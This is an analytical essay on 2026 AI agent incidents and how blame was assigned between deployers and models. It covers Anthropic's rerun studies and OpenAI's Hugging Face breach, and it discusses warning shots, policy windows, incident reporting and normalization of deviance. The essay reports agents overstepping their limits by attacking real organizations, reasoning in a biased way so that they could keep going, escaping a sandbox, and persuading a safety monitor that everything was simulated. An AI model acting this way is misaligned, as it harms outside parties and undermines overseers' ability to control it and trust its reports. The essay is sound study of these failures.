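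In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model that lets it take actions.) The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Details in the same report showed that this explanation was incomplete. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious package would be wrong if it was on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Only the third model, an internal research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

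Anthropic later revised its account in a longer alignment assessment. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

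Some of the new evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records, after changing what they could see. If the incidents had been honest misunderstandings, clearer signs that the targets were real should have stopped the models.

| Model | Original run | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Identified the company as real and continued | Continued much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorized the attack |
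| Claude Mythos 5 | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued | Continued despite stronger signs that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Concluded that the target was real and stopped | Continued in most reruns |

The Opus 4.7 results give the deployer explanation some support, because clearer limits on the exercise might have prevented that attack. The other two results are harder to explain that way. Mythos 5 continued when the signs became clearer, and separate copies were much more likely to identify the same evidence as real when they saw it without the rest of the task. The internal model's decision to stop, which had looked like the most encouraging result in the July report, may have been luck.

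Anthropic also tested several models in a simulated copy of a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All of them had the same configuration, so the difference must come from the models. Anthropic sells the newer models and has an interest in showing improvement, so these numbers deserve some caution. The newer models also acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

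The longer assessment also raised the total to four incidents in seven runs, because Anthropic's first search had missed one from January 2026. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside organizations after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the result as a problem with the companies that supply tests, because all four incidents happened in environments built by one contractor. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Poor isolation can explain why all four models could reach the internet, but it doesn't explain what they did there or show that they behaved well.

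Both causes were necessary, as in the Kiro outage, but here Anthropic had records showing that the model's behavior was a problem in its own right. If it had stopped at its July explanation, it would have fixed the test environments and might never have learned how Mythos 5 handled evidence against its assumptions. That would have been a real case of the mistake made by the hospital that stops using a triage model on children and never checks how the model ranks adults.

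OpenAI also ended up with a mixed explanation. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers both misalignment in training and gaps in the company's safeguards. OpenAI's technical report has separate lessons for security and alignment, including a discussion of reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to score well. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still thought the company was wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary.

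### Could better precautions have been enough?

Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone lost the ability to control these agents. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the world's best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. The two positions are partly about different ways of preventing harm, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

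A company can prevent an agent from attacking outsiders by disconnecting it from the internet, watching it closely and shutting it down at the first alert. OpenAI failed to do this, and nothing about its models excuses the decision to resume work on July 7. Training a model that won't attack outsiders even when it can is a different problem, and Anthropic's assessment suggests that nobody has reliably solved it. Toner's claim is too strong when applied to containing agents, and Nguyen and colleagues say little about how to train safer ones.

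The British test shows why the second problem matters. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, but the model still took what Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls a series of unauthorized actions. A critic could still blame the institute for running the model without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. But deployers can't disconnect agents that need the internet to do their work, as many commercial agents do. According to Bloomberg, Lahav himself thinks controlled internet access may be the best way to test some hacking abilities.

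After a later incident at OpenAI, negligence by a few engineers in July was no longer enough to explain the company's failures. OpenAI had strengthened its security and begun responding faster to incidents, but its newest model still escaped from a sandbox on September 20, according to Mowshowitz in *What Also Happened*. This could mean that the improvements were inadequate or that containment becomes harder as models become more capable.

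The agents' records can also mislead people who use them to assign blame. METR used AI models to help read the agents' messages, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis. Anthropic found something similar when it tested a monitoring system on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and raised no alarm. An explanation that blames the deployer can therefore look more convincing than it should if investigators accept the model's account of its mistake without checking it.

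### What officials and companies did

Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US Senate subcommittee, and state attorneys general, some acting together and others, including Alabama's and Montana's, acting alone. They complain that much of the public language around these inquiries describes the agents as rogue.

The titles of the announcements suggest that officials framed the breaches in more varied ways. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, announced an investigation into OpenAI for hacking and the "existential risk of AI products", which combines a complaint about the company's conduct with a fear about the technology. The attorneys general of Alabama and Montana announced investigations of a data breach, a familiar kind of corporate failure, and Alabama's title named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. A title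 is weak evidence of how officials will conduct an inquiry, but these two at least start with the company and not with the agents' intentions.

The FTC's inquiry is weaker evidence of a response to the breaches because it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026). The breaches may have widened the inquiry or drawn attention to it, but they can't have caused it.

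U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents and containment failures. He told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because companies still decide whether to report such events. He co-sponsors an AI bill called the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

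Lawmakers can make reporting mandatory without settling who was at fault. A company would have to report an agent that reached a real target whether the cause was a wrong setting or a reckless model, and investigators could work out the cause afterward. The case for a shutdown power depends more on the fear that a model will be hard to control. Someone who accepted Lahav's explanation could support mandatory reporting and see little use for a shutdown power.

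On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Internal controls are a remedy for poor management, so the accord fits the view that companies had been careless, but it leaves them to correct themselves. Critics of small fixes worry about this outcome, although there is no evidence that the accord reduced demand for a law.

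Companies made more immediate changes. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records, and later set requirements for outside testers. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI paused work on its newest model again after the escape on September 20. He credits the company with taking incidents much more seriously than before, but criticizes it for announcing them slowly and on Friday afternoons.

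Lahav said that Irregular's configuration took less than a day to fix, whereas OpenAI stopped work on a model until it could find additional protections. Such a pause is hard to justify if the only problem is a wrong setting, so OpenAI implied that it doubted the model as well as its engineers. OpenAI has also called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

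OpenAI's treatment of its own staff may influence who gets blamed next. Nguyen and colleagues note that the company fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes. They consider this revealing, though the firings alone don't establish the company's reasons.

### What the polls can show

Reuters/Ipsos polls found that the share of people with a negative view of AI's impact rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, so a difference of up to four points could be due to chance. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, before either poll, so the change doesn't compare opinion before and after that disclosure.

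Too much happened between the two months to credit any one explanation. METR published its account of the coordinated attack on August 26. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Huo (2026) reported in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that his resignation and the attack together captured public attention. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* used both to argue that governments should regulate aggressively. Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk also called for slower AI development.

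The public heard competing explanations of the breaches during the same weeks. Some people read that engineers had ignored alerts, others read that a swarm of agents had hidden its plans, and many probably read both. People also choose their news. A regular reader of Townhall may have been more likely to see engineers blamed and already less likely to support new regulation. Even a poll that recorded what people had read therefore couldn't show that the explanation changed their minds.

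The question also doesn't separate worry about models from distrust of companies, since either could lead a person to call AI's impact negative.

Polling in 2026 also found that people worried more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. This doesn't necessarily support explanations that blame people for the breaches, because someone who uses AI to do harm usually means to. The engineers at OpenAI and Irregular didn't intend to attack anyone, and the models weren't following an order to attack. A respondent asked to choose between a malicious human and an independent machine can't express concern about a careless company whose model acts recklessly.

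## Can a failure blamed on a deployer serve as a warning shot?

In September 2026, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois wrote that the attack on Hugging Face "should serve as a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI has used the same phrase. In writing on AI risk, a warning shot is a non-catastrophic AI failure that leads people to take a larger danger seriously and act on it. Someone who thinks careless engineers caused the failure may not see a larger danger.

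### Revealing misalignment or changing minds

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" in several ways. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in the online guide AISafety.info, traces the term to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Some people now apply it to any event caused by AI that inspires concern, while others reserve it for disasters such as mass deaths. An AI's failed attempt to break out of its safeguards would count only under the broader definition.

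In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defined warning shots by how the AI behaves, as cases in which people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking in fairly weak systems. His examples include lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorized access to resources. He considers such behavior important evidence about how well the system's training methods work, and so about other systems trained the same way.

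Under this definition, whether a failure is a warning shot depends on its cause. If an engineer had ordered an agent to attack a company, the attack would be little evidence of what the agent does when nobody asks for harm. But a failure can still be a warning shot if the deployer made a mistake. Carlsmith expects researchers to provoke power-seeking on purpose, in environments they believe they control. OpenAI likewise disabled safeguards to see what its models could do. The weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but whether the failure meets Carlsmith's definition depends on what the agents were trying to do.

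Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, instead defined warning shots by their effect on people, asking for examples of events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were skeptical of existential risk from AI. One person replied that a well-written book could do this. Another objected that the bar was too high, since even Covid-19 probably wouldn't meet it for pandemics, and said that some failures would work as warnings only if people were willing to generalize from them.

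If a warning shot is any event that changes people's minds about AI risk, a false explanation of a failure can matter as much as a true one. A company could prevent warranted concern by wrongly blaming an employee, and a journalist could cause unwarranted concern by wrongly calling a model rogue. Longoni and colleagues found that people readily generalize from one algorithm to another, which suggests that some concern would remain after a company's explanation. However, their participants generalized to similar algorithms doing similar work, which is a much smaller step than generalizing from an office agent to an AI that could threaten humanity.

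In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the idea of a warning shot is circular, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they are waiting for one are only saying that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. After the same near miss, one person decides that the danger is serious and another decides that it is overblown because nothing bad happened. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. If a deployer gives a system the wrong permission, the failure is even easier to dismiss as a bug, since the deployer can correct the permission without changing the model.

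### Eight conditions for a successful warning

Some AI safety researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) judge possible warning shots by eight conditions. The table applies these conditions to the Kiro outage (a minor deployment failure) and the Hugging Face attack (a major breach).

| Condition | What it requires | Kiro outage | Hugging Face attack |
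|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Met | Met |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse | Probably met | Probably met, though models are already more capable |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Not met, as one cost-tracking service failed in one region | Partly met, as the story was frightening but disrupted few lives |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to create a shared moment | Not met, as the public learned of it two months later | Mostly met, though details emerged over months |
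| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change | Not met, as outages are familiar | Met for much of the public, but less so for AI developers |
| Attribution | People find it hard to deny that AI played a major part | Disputed by Amazon | Mostly met, as OpenAI named its models |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Little sign of this | Partly met, as some people called for a slowdown |
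| Available response | A well-developed policy already has influential supporters | A small one, peer review | Several bills and proposals |

The Kiro outage would not have served as a warning shot even if Amazon had blamed the agent, because few people would have been alarmed to learn that an AI had taken down a page for tracking cloud costs. For a failure this small, Amazon's explanation affects its customers' opinion of Kiro much more than the public's opinion of AI.

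The Hugging Face attack did better, but although the agents behind it were skillful, it didn't disrupt most people's lives. Past cyberattacks suggest that disruption people feel themselves impresses them more than a hacker's skill. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security industry. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was technically simpler and never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and Americans lined up for gas.

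Blaming the deployer can affect several of the conditions for a warning shot. It most directly affects whether people attribute the failure to AI, although they can accept that an engineer was careless and still see that AI was involved, as participants often did in the experiments on blame. It can also make a surprising event seem ordinary, because people have heard of failures caused by wrong settings before. It also influences which policy looks like the right response, since mandatory peer review addresses a missing approval better than a ban on training larger models does.

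Blaming a deployer can produce backlash that doesn't count toward a warning shot, because the eight conditions require people to turn against AI development in particular. Suppose a bank's agent moves customers' money to the wrong accounts, everyone blames the bank, and lawmakers pass strict rules on how banks use agents. That would be a success for the oversight argument but a failed warning shot under the eight conditions, because nobody would have turned against the development of more powerful models.

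### Why skeptics don't expect to be saved by a warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people can't learn much from a disaster unless they already understand what it would mean. They imagine an AI that controls intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimize costs and suffering. The first hospital blames a power failure, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, most of the public has settled on an earlier explanation or moved on.

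Nobody has to lie in this scenario, because each hospital sees only its own deaths and naturally suspects a local mistake first. The campaigners conclude that advocates have to explain the risks before a disaster, so that people recognize it when it happens. They give ChatGPT as an example of a warning that worked on prepared minds, since people who had been sure that computers couldn't hold a conversation understood that something had changed when they saw one do it.

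Other skeptics doubt that a convincing warning would come in time. One of them asked a researcher what would change his mind, and the researcher said it would take an AI seizing control of a data center, by which point it could be too late to stop the AI. They also cite a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The participants who were skeptical of the risk put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise this to only 0.25% after AI failures that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage, and to 1% if independent testers found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. However, the participants were predicting their own reactions, and people may respond more strongly to a real disaster than to one in a questionnaire.

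Carlsmith is more optimistic that warning shots will occur but gives three reasons why they may not be enough. People can recognize a problem without solving it, or correct a model's visible behavior but leave its aims unchanged. More capable models will be better at predicting which behavior humans will catch, so there may be fewer failures even if the models are no safer. And some companies will continue anyway because they think the risk is small or the profits are worth it.

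Blaming deployers would make the second problem worse. Suppose companies blame each failure on a wrong setting, correct the setting, and then see fewer failures. The decline could come from the corrected settings or from newer models being better at avoiding detection, but the companies would naturally conclude that the settings had been the problem.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain the third problem. In its model of a race to build advanced AI, a catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally. A warning shot can convince both that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but this makes leading and following less attractive by the same amount, so neither has a new reason to slow down. A competitor that thinks its system is safer than its rival's may even speed up. Blaming the rival's engineers could encourage this belief,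 because a company that considers its own staff more careful may conclude that it should win the race.

In the model, a warning shot makes a difference only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to hold companies liable. The effect then depends heavily on who gets the blame. Holding AI developers liable could slow the race, but if liability stops at the hospital or bank that deployed the system, developers' incentives would stay mostly the same.

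### What makes a failure instructive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, argue that a field can learn from failure only if it understands its technology. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their example is Apollo 1, whose crew of three died when the cabin caught fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers identified the probable cause as a wire with worn insulation near a leak-prone cooling line. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the pressure inside stopped the crew from opening the hatch. NASA built a new spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded.

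The aviation industry learns in the same way. Investigators examine every airplane crash in such detail that, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, fatal accidents occur less than once per 20 million flight hours. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

Anthropic's reruns of its own breaches a year later partly answer this. The reruns went further than retraining a model and hoping it worked, but not as far as NASA's investigation. Anthropic could describe when Mythos 5 ignored evidence, but it did not trace the behavior to a mechanism that engineers could remove, the way NASA could remove flammable materials from a cabin.

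When a deployer sets a wrong permission, an investigator can find it in a log, correct it and confirm that the correction works. Investigators will therefore usually find it easier to prove a deployer's mistake than a fault in a model, even when both contributed to the failure. If so, official explanations will tend to emphasize deployers' mistakes even if no company tries to influence them. This is an inference from how the two kinds of evidence differ, and nobody seems to have measured it.

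### Policy windows

The hopeful view of warning shots is based on how companies now build AI. Developers replace their models frequently, and a model can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Both facts make it more likely that a model will try something dangerous and fail where people can see it, whereas early writers on AI safety often assumed that an AI would seem fine until it was too late to stop. After a visible failure, advocates can ask officials to respond to something that has already happened rather than to a forecast, which may make it possible to discuss policies that had seemed politically impossible.

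Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, attached conditions of this kind to his support. Before the breaches, he wrote that much stronger regulation might be justified if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write good rules. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development. The breaches may have contributed to this, but so may the growing abilities of Anthropic's own models.

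Political scientists have studied this process in other fields. John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems, proposals and political conditions. When the streams come together, they open a "policy window" in which advocates can attach an existing proposal to a problem that has suddenly become urgent. According to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a focusing event, which is sudden, rare and harmful, can open such a window by revealing harm and mobilizing groups to address it. But focusing events work differently in different areas of policy.

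In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy and others don't. The comparison supports the skeptics' view that a disaster doesn't guarantee policy change, but also the hopeful view that it can lead to progress on a stalled issue if somebody has a proposal ready.

The response to the Hugging Face attack closely followed Kingdon's pattern. House members unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI came forward, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. They are unlikely to have written it from scratch in two days. The sponsors' press release also cited the Trump administration's earlier use of export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI,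 Hugging Face hack*. The sponsors probably wanted the bill before the attack, which gave them a new argument for it.

Other lawmakers cited the same event in support of different proposals. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte used it to argue for more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. Representative Lori Trahan used Anthropic's breaches to argue for the FRONTIER Act. The three state lawmakers proposed that AI companies negotiate a common pace of development and let outsiders verify it. None of these proposals is the only reasonable response to the breaches, and Congress had not passed any of the bills by early October.

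A crisis can also open a policy window for the wrong response. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans sped up their own research. At a Senate hearing on AI agents on September 30, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. If policy windows work this way, advocates with a plan may not need the public to agree on what caused the crisis.

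### The contest over the cause

Groups fight over the cause of an event because some explanations suit their proposals better. The political scientist Deborah Stone called these competing accounts "causal stories". People who want a new law try to show that the event resulted from someone's choices, while those they blame prefer to call it an accident. Birkland (2018) also notes that advocates can use an event to argue more effectively. He is cautious about the idea that events reduce ambiguity and so speed up policies that address the "real" problem.

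After the Hugging Face attack, many groups that wanted new rules attributed the attack to OpenAI's choices. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) argued that the company had chosen the model, the test conditions, the goals and which safeguards to leave out. He called the result a "foreseeable governance failure" and wanted legally enforceable standards. Dozens of public interest groups made a similar argument when they asked Congress to investigate.

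Senator Josh Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). His hearing was titled "Rogue AI", but he argued there that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu quoted him as saying, "If you break it, you pay for it."

OpenAI faced calls for rules on development even though people were blamed for the breaches, because it had both built the models and run the test. A rule on how it tests unreleased models covers both roles. If a hospital had lost control of an agent it had bought, the same kind of blame would have supported rules for hospitals. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about failures in which the deployer and developer are separate companies.

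After the accident at Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, the official explanation of the cause shaped the reforms. The presidential commission blamed human failures more than equipment, and it faulted managers and regulators as well as operators. Regulators then tightened requirements for operators' training and staffing and ordered improvements to control rooms. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reviews their training programs. Regulators also required some equipment changes, so the commission's finding did not completely determine the reforms.

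The oversight argument predicts reforms like these when an inquiry blames the organization running a dangerous technology. But the public did not conclude that nuclear power was safe with a competent operator. AISafety.info describes the accident as a turning point in Americans' perception of nuclear risks. Much of the alarm came in the first days, months before the commission reported its findings, so those findings had more opportunity to influence regulators than to calm the public.

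Lawmakers may require safer equipment even after an accident is blamed on people. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, investigators blamed a tired crew member, a captain impaired by alcohol, and poor supervision by the company and the Coast Guard. Congress had been debating oil spill liability for more than a decade. In 1990 it passed a law that increased liability and required new tankers to have double hulls, which limit the damage from an accident no matter who is steering. After an engineer's mistake, a lawmaker could argue for safer AI models on the same grounds, since engineers will make other mistakes.

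### Reporting failures before anyone agrees on the cause

A failure may lead to better reporting even when people disagree about who was to blame. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed about whether the crew or air traffic control was more responsible. Investigators also found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which pilots and controllers could report such mistakes. People could see that the earlier report should have reached other airlines without agreeing on who was to blame for the crash.

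AI companies had a similar gap in 2026, when Anthropic discovered its January breach only after OpenAI's announcement in July. If companies had been required to look for and report such events, OpenAI and Irregular might have learned of the danger months earlier.

Such a rule needs a trigger that doesn't depend on fault. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on examples from other industries. American nuclear regulators require reports of many events that could lead to serious harm, even if they came nowhere near causing it. The National Institutes of Health counts any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, including a spill that makes nobody ill. The National Transportation Safety Board requires reports of some malfunctions that hurt no one.

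An AI rule modeled on the one for laboratories could require a report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the forbidden internet access it saw on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the company had blamed a weak sandbox, regulators would still have had a reason to ask about the model.

The AI Incident Database already works in a similar way. Its editors accept an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). This wording lets them record a case like the Kiro outage without deciding whether Amazon or the newspaper's sources are right. But a public database can't make a company hand over its logs, and official definitions are less consistent. *Designing escalation criteria for international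 AI incident response* (2026) notes that the OECD found laws and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether someone must have been harmed.

Regulators also have to decide which reports belong together. Under the EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms, several small incidents with the same root cause can together count as a major one. Grouping AI failures this way could conceal a pattern, because if five hospitals each blame their own staff for a bad decision by the same model, the reports appear to have five different causes. If hospitals also had to report which model was involved, a regulator could notice the connection.

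Disputed events seem less likely to lead to restrictions that impose more than paperwork on powerful groups. Yudkowsky and Soares use Covid-19 as an example. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to justify banning research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research continued around the world with few limits, and they suspected that the political fight over the virus's origin had made a ban harder.

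Investigation powers fall between a reporting rule and a ban, because they can help settle the dispute. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Unlike METR's investigators, a congressional committee can subpoena executives' emails, which could reveal what managers knew. The emails would be less useful for explaining why the models attacked another company, so investigators would also need authority to rerun the models.

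## Do repeated failures explained as mistakes make people stop noticing?

Reporting rules and investigations achieve little if everyone has lost interest after many failures. Companies that explain each failure as a mistake could gradually reduce interest among the public, their own staff, or both.

Desensitization is a weakening response to failures as they recur. Someone who was shocked by the first news story about an AI agent deleting a database may skip the fifth. Normalization of deviance happens when an organization comes to accept departures from safe practice because no disaster has followed. An engineer who has skipped a required approval 40 times without trouble may no longer think of it as a departure. Evidence of one isn't evidence of the other, because a newspaper reader knows little about the failure and can do little about it, while the engineer knows the details and has a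 deadline.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had. They tested how much rubber a ring could lose and still work. They concluded that the damage was well within that limit and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. This was careful work, but it changed the standard from no damage to limited damage.

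Vaughan found the same sequence after later flights. Engineers saw damage, reported it formally, analyzed it, classified it as an acceptable risk and cleared the next launch. The shuttle's safe return then seemed to confirm the analysis, and only worse damage worried anyone after that. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. That spring, the first ring in one joint failed to seal at all, and the gas damaged the backup ring. NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem and then waived the restriction for each flight.

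The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on that cold flight in 1985. NASA managers objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a warm day. The engineers suspected that cold stiffened the rubber, but they didn't know at what temperature the seal would fail, and their company had accepted damaged rings for years. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

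Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules, although she had expected them to have broken rules to keep to a schedule. In NASA's culture, engineers had to support technical claims with numbers, but they had few, and flying with damaged rings had become normal.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast this account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly trade safety for profit. They consider the amoral calculator a more comfortable explanation. An organization can dismiss a bad manager, but it's much harder to change a routine that competent people consider safe. Similarly, when a company attributes an AI failure to a careless engineer who was doing what everyone on the team did, it's much easier to dismiss the engineer than to change the team's routine.

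### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in past disasters and argue that all four now operate at the companies building the most advanced AI.

| Mechanism | Historical example | What they see in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times, and people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
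| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning with damaged O-rings | Each model that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests of the next |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled routine faults informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee | Developers define, run and enforce their own safety tests |

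Vaughan also uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure can keep a warning from people able to act on it, even when nobody hides anything. The warning may be on file, but work is divided among teams and reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy. This is why Barkett and colleagues think a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift toward disaster.

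Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove little. Researchers have resigned from AI companies over safety and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which is consistent with normalization but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that a company that changes its policies after discovering something new about safety is probably learning, while normalization is more likely if the changes follow a competitor's moves. They leave this test to future research.

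Some of their claims about the present also have weak support. They write that the burden of proof in AI has shifted to those who argue for caution, as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before the current race to release chatbots and agents. They also cite OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack as proof that worries about scheming models are no longer hypothetical, but that is a claim about what the agents did. Normalization is about how the staff responded, so the better evidence is that OpenAI's staff saw alerts before the attack and let the agents continue. Even so, the episode lasted about nine weeks, while NASA's standards slipped over more than four years, and a few hurried misjudgments could look the same as normalization from outside.

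All three of Barkett and colleagues' historical cases ended in disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure. Nearly every large organization has deadlines, past successes and a division of labor, so a researcher would also have to count the organizations that had no accident to judge how dangerous this combination is. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review collected studies that applied the concept, so it was likely to find normalization in every industry it covered.

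Research on NASA's unmanned missions avoids part of this problem, because it wasn't limited to flights that ended badly. Business professor Peter Madsen studied anomalies on two decades of these flights, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Near misses were more likely to be reported in periods when NASA gave safety priority over other goals. The study supports the idea that organizations under pressure overlook warnings, but it doesn't show that overlooking them leads to disaster.

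The analogy has another weakness. Engineers could measure an O-ring, and NASA had a written standard that the rings failed to meet. AI developers have few agreed standards for how a model should behave, so it is hard to say when they have departed from one. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse, since a practice that would violate a mature standard becomes the standard. They may be right, but the lack of agreed standards also makes the claim harder to check.

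The concept fits deployment better than development, even though Barkett and colleagues write mainly about developers. A rule that a second person must approve changes to a live system is clear, and compliance can be checked in the logs. "User error" would be a fair description of the December outage if AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes without a second approval only once, but if they had often done so before, the phrase would hide the earlier violations. Amazon hasn't published the records needed to tell which happened.

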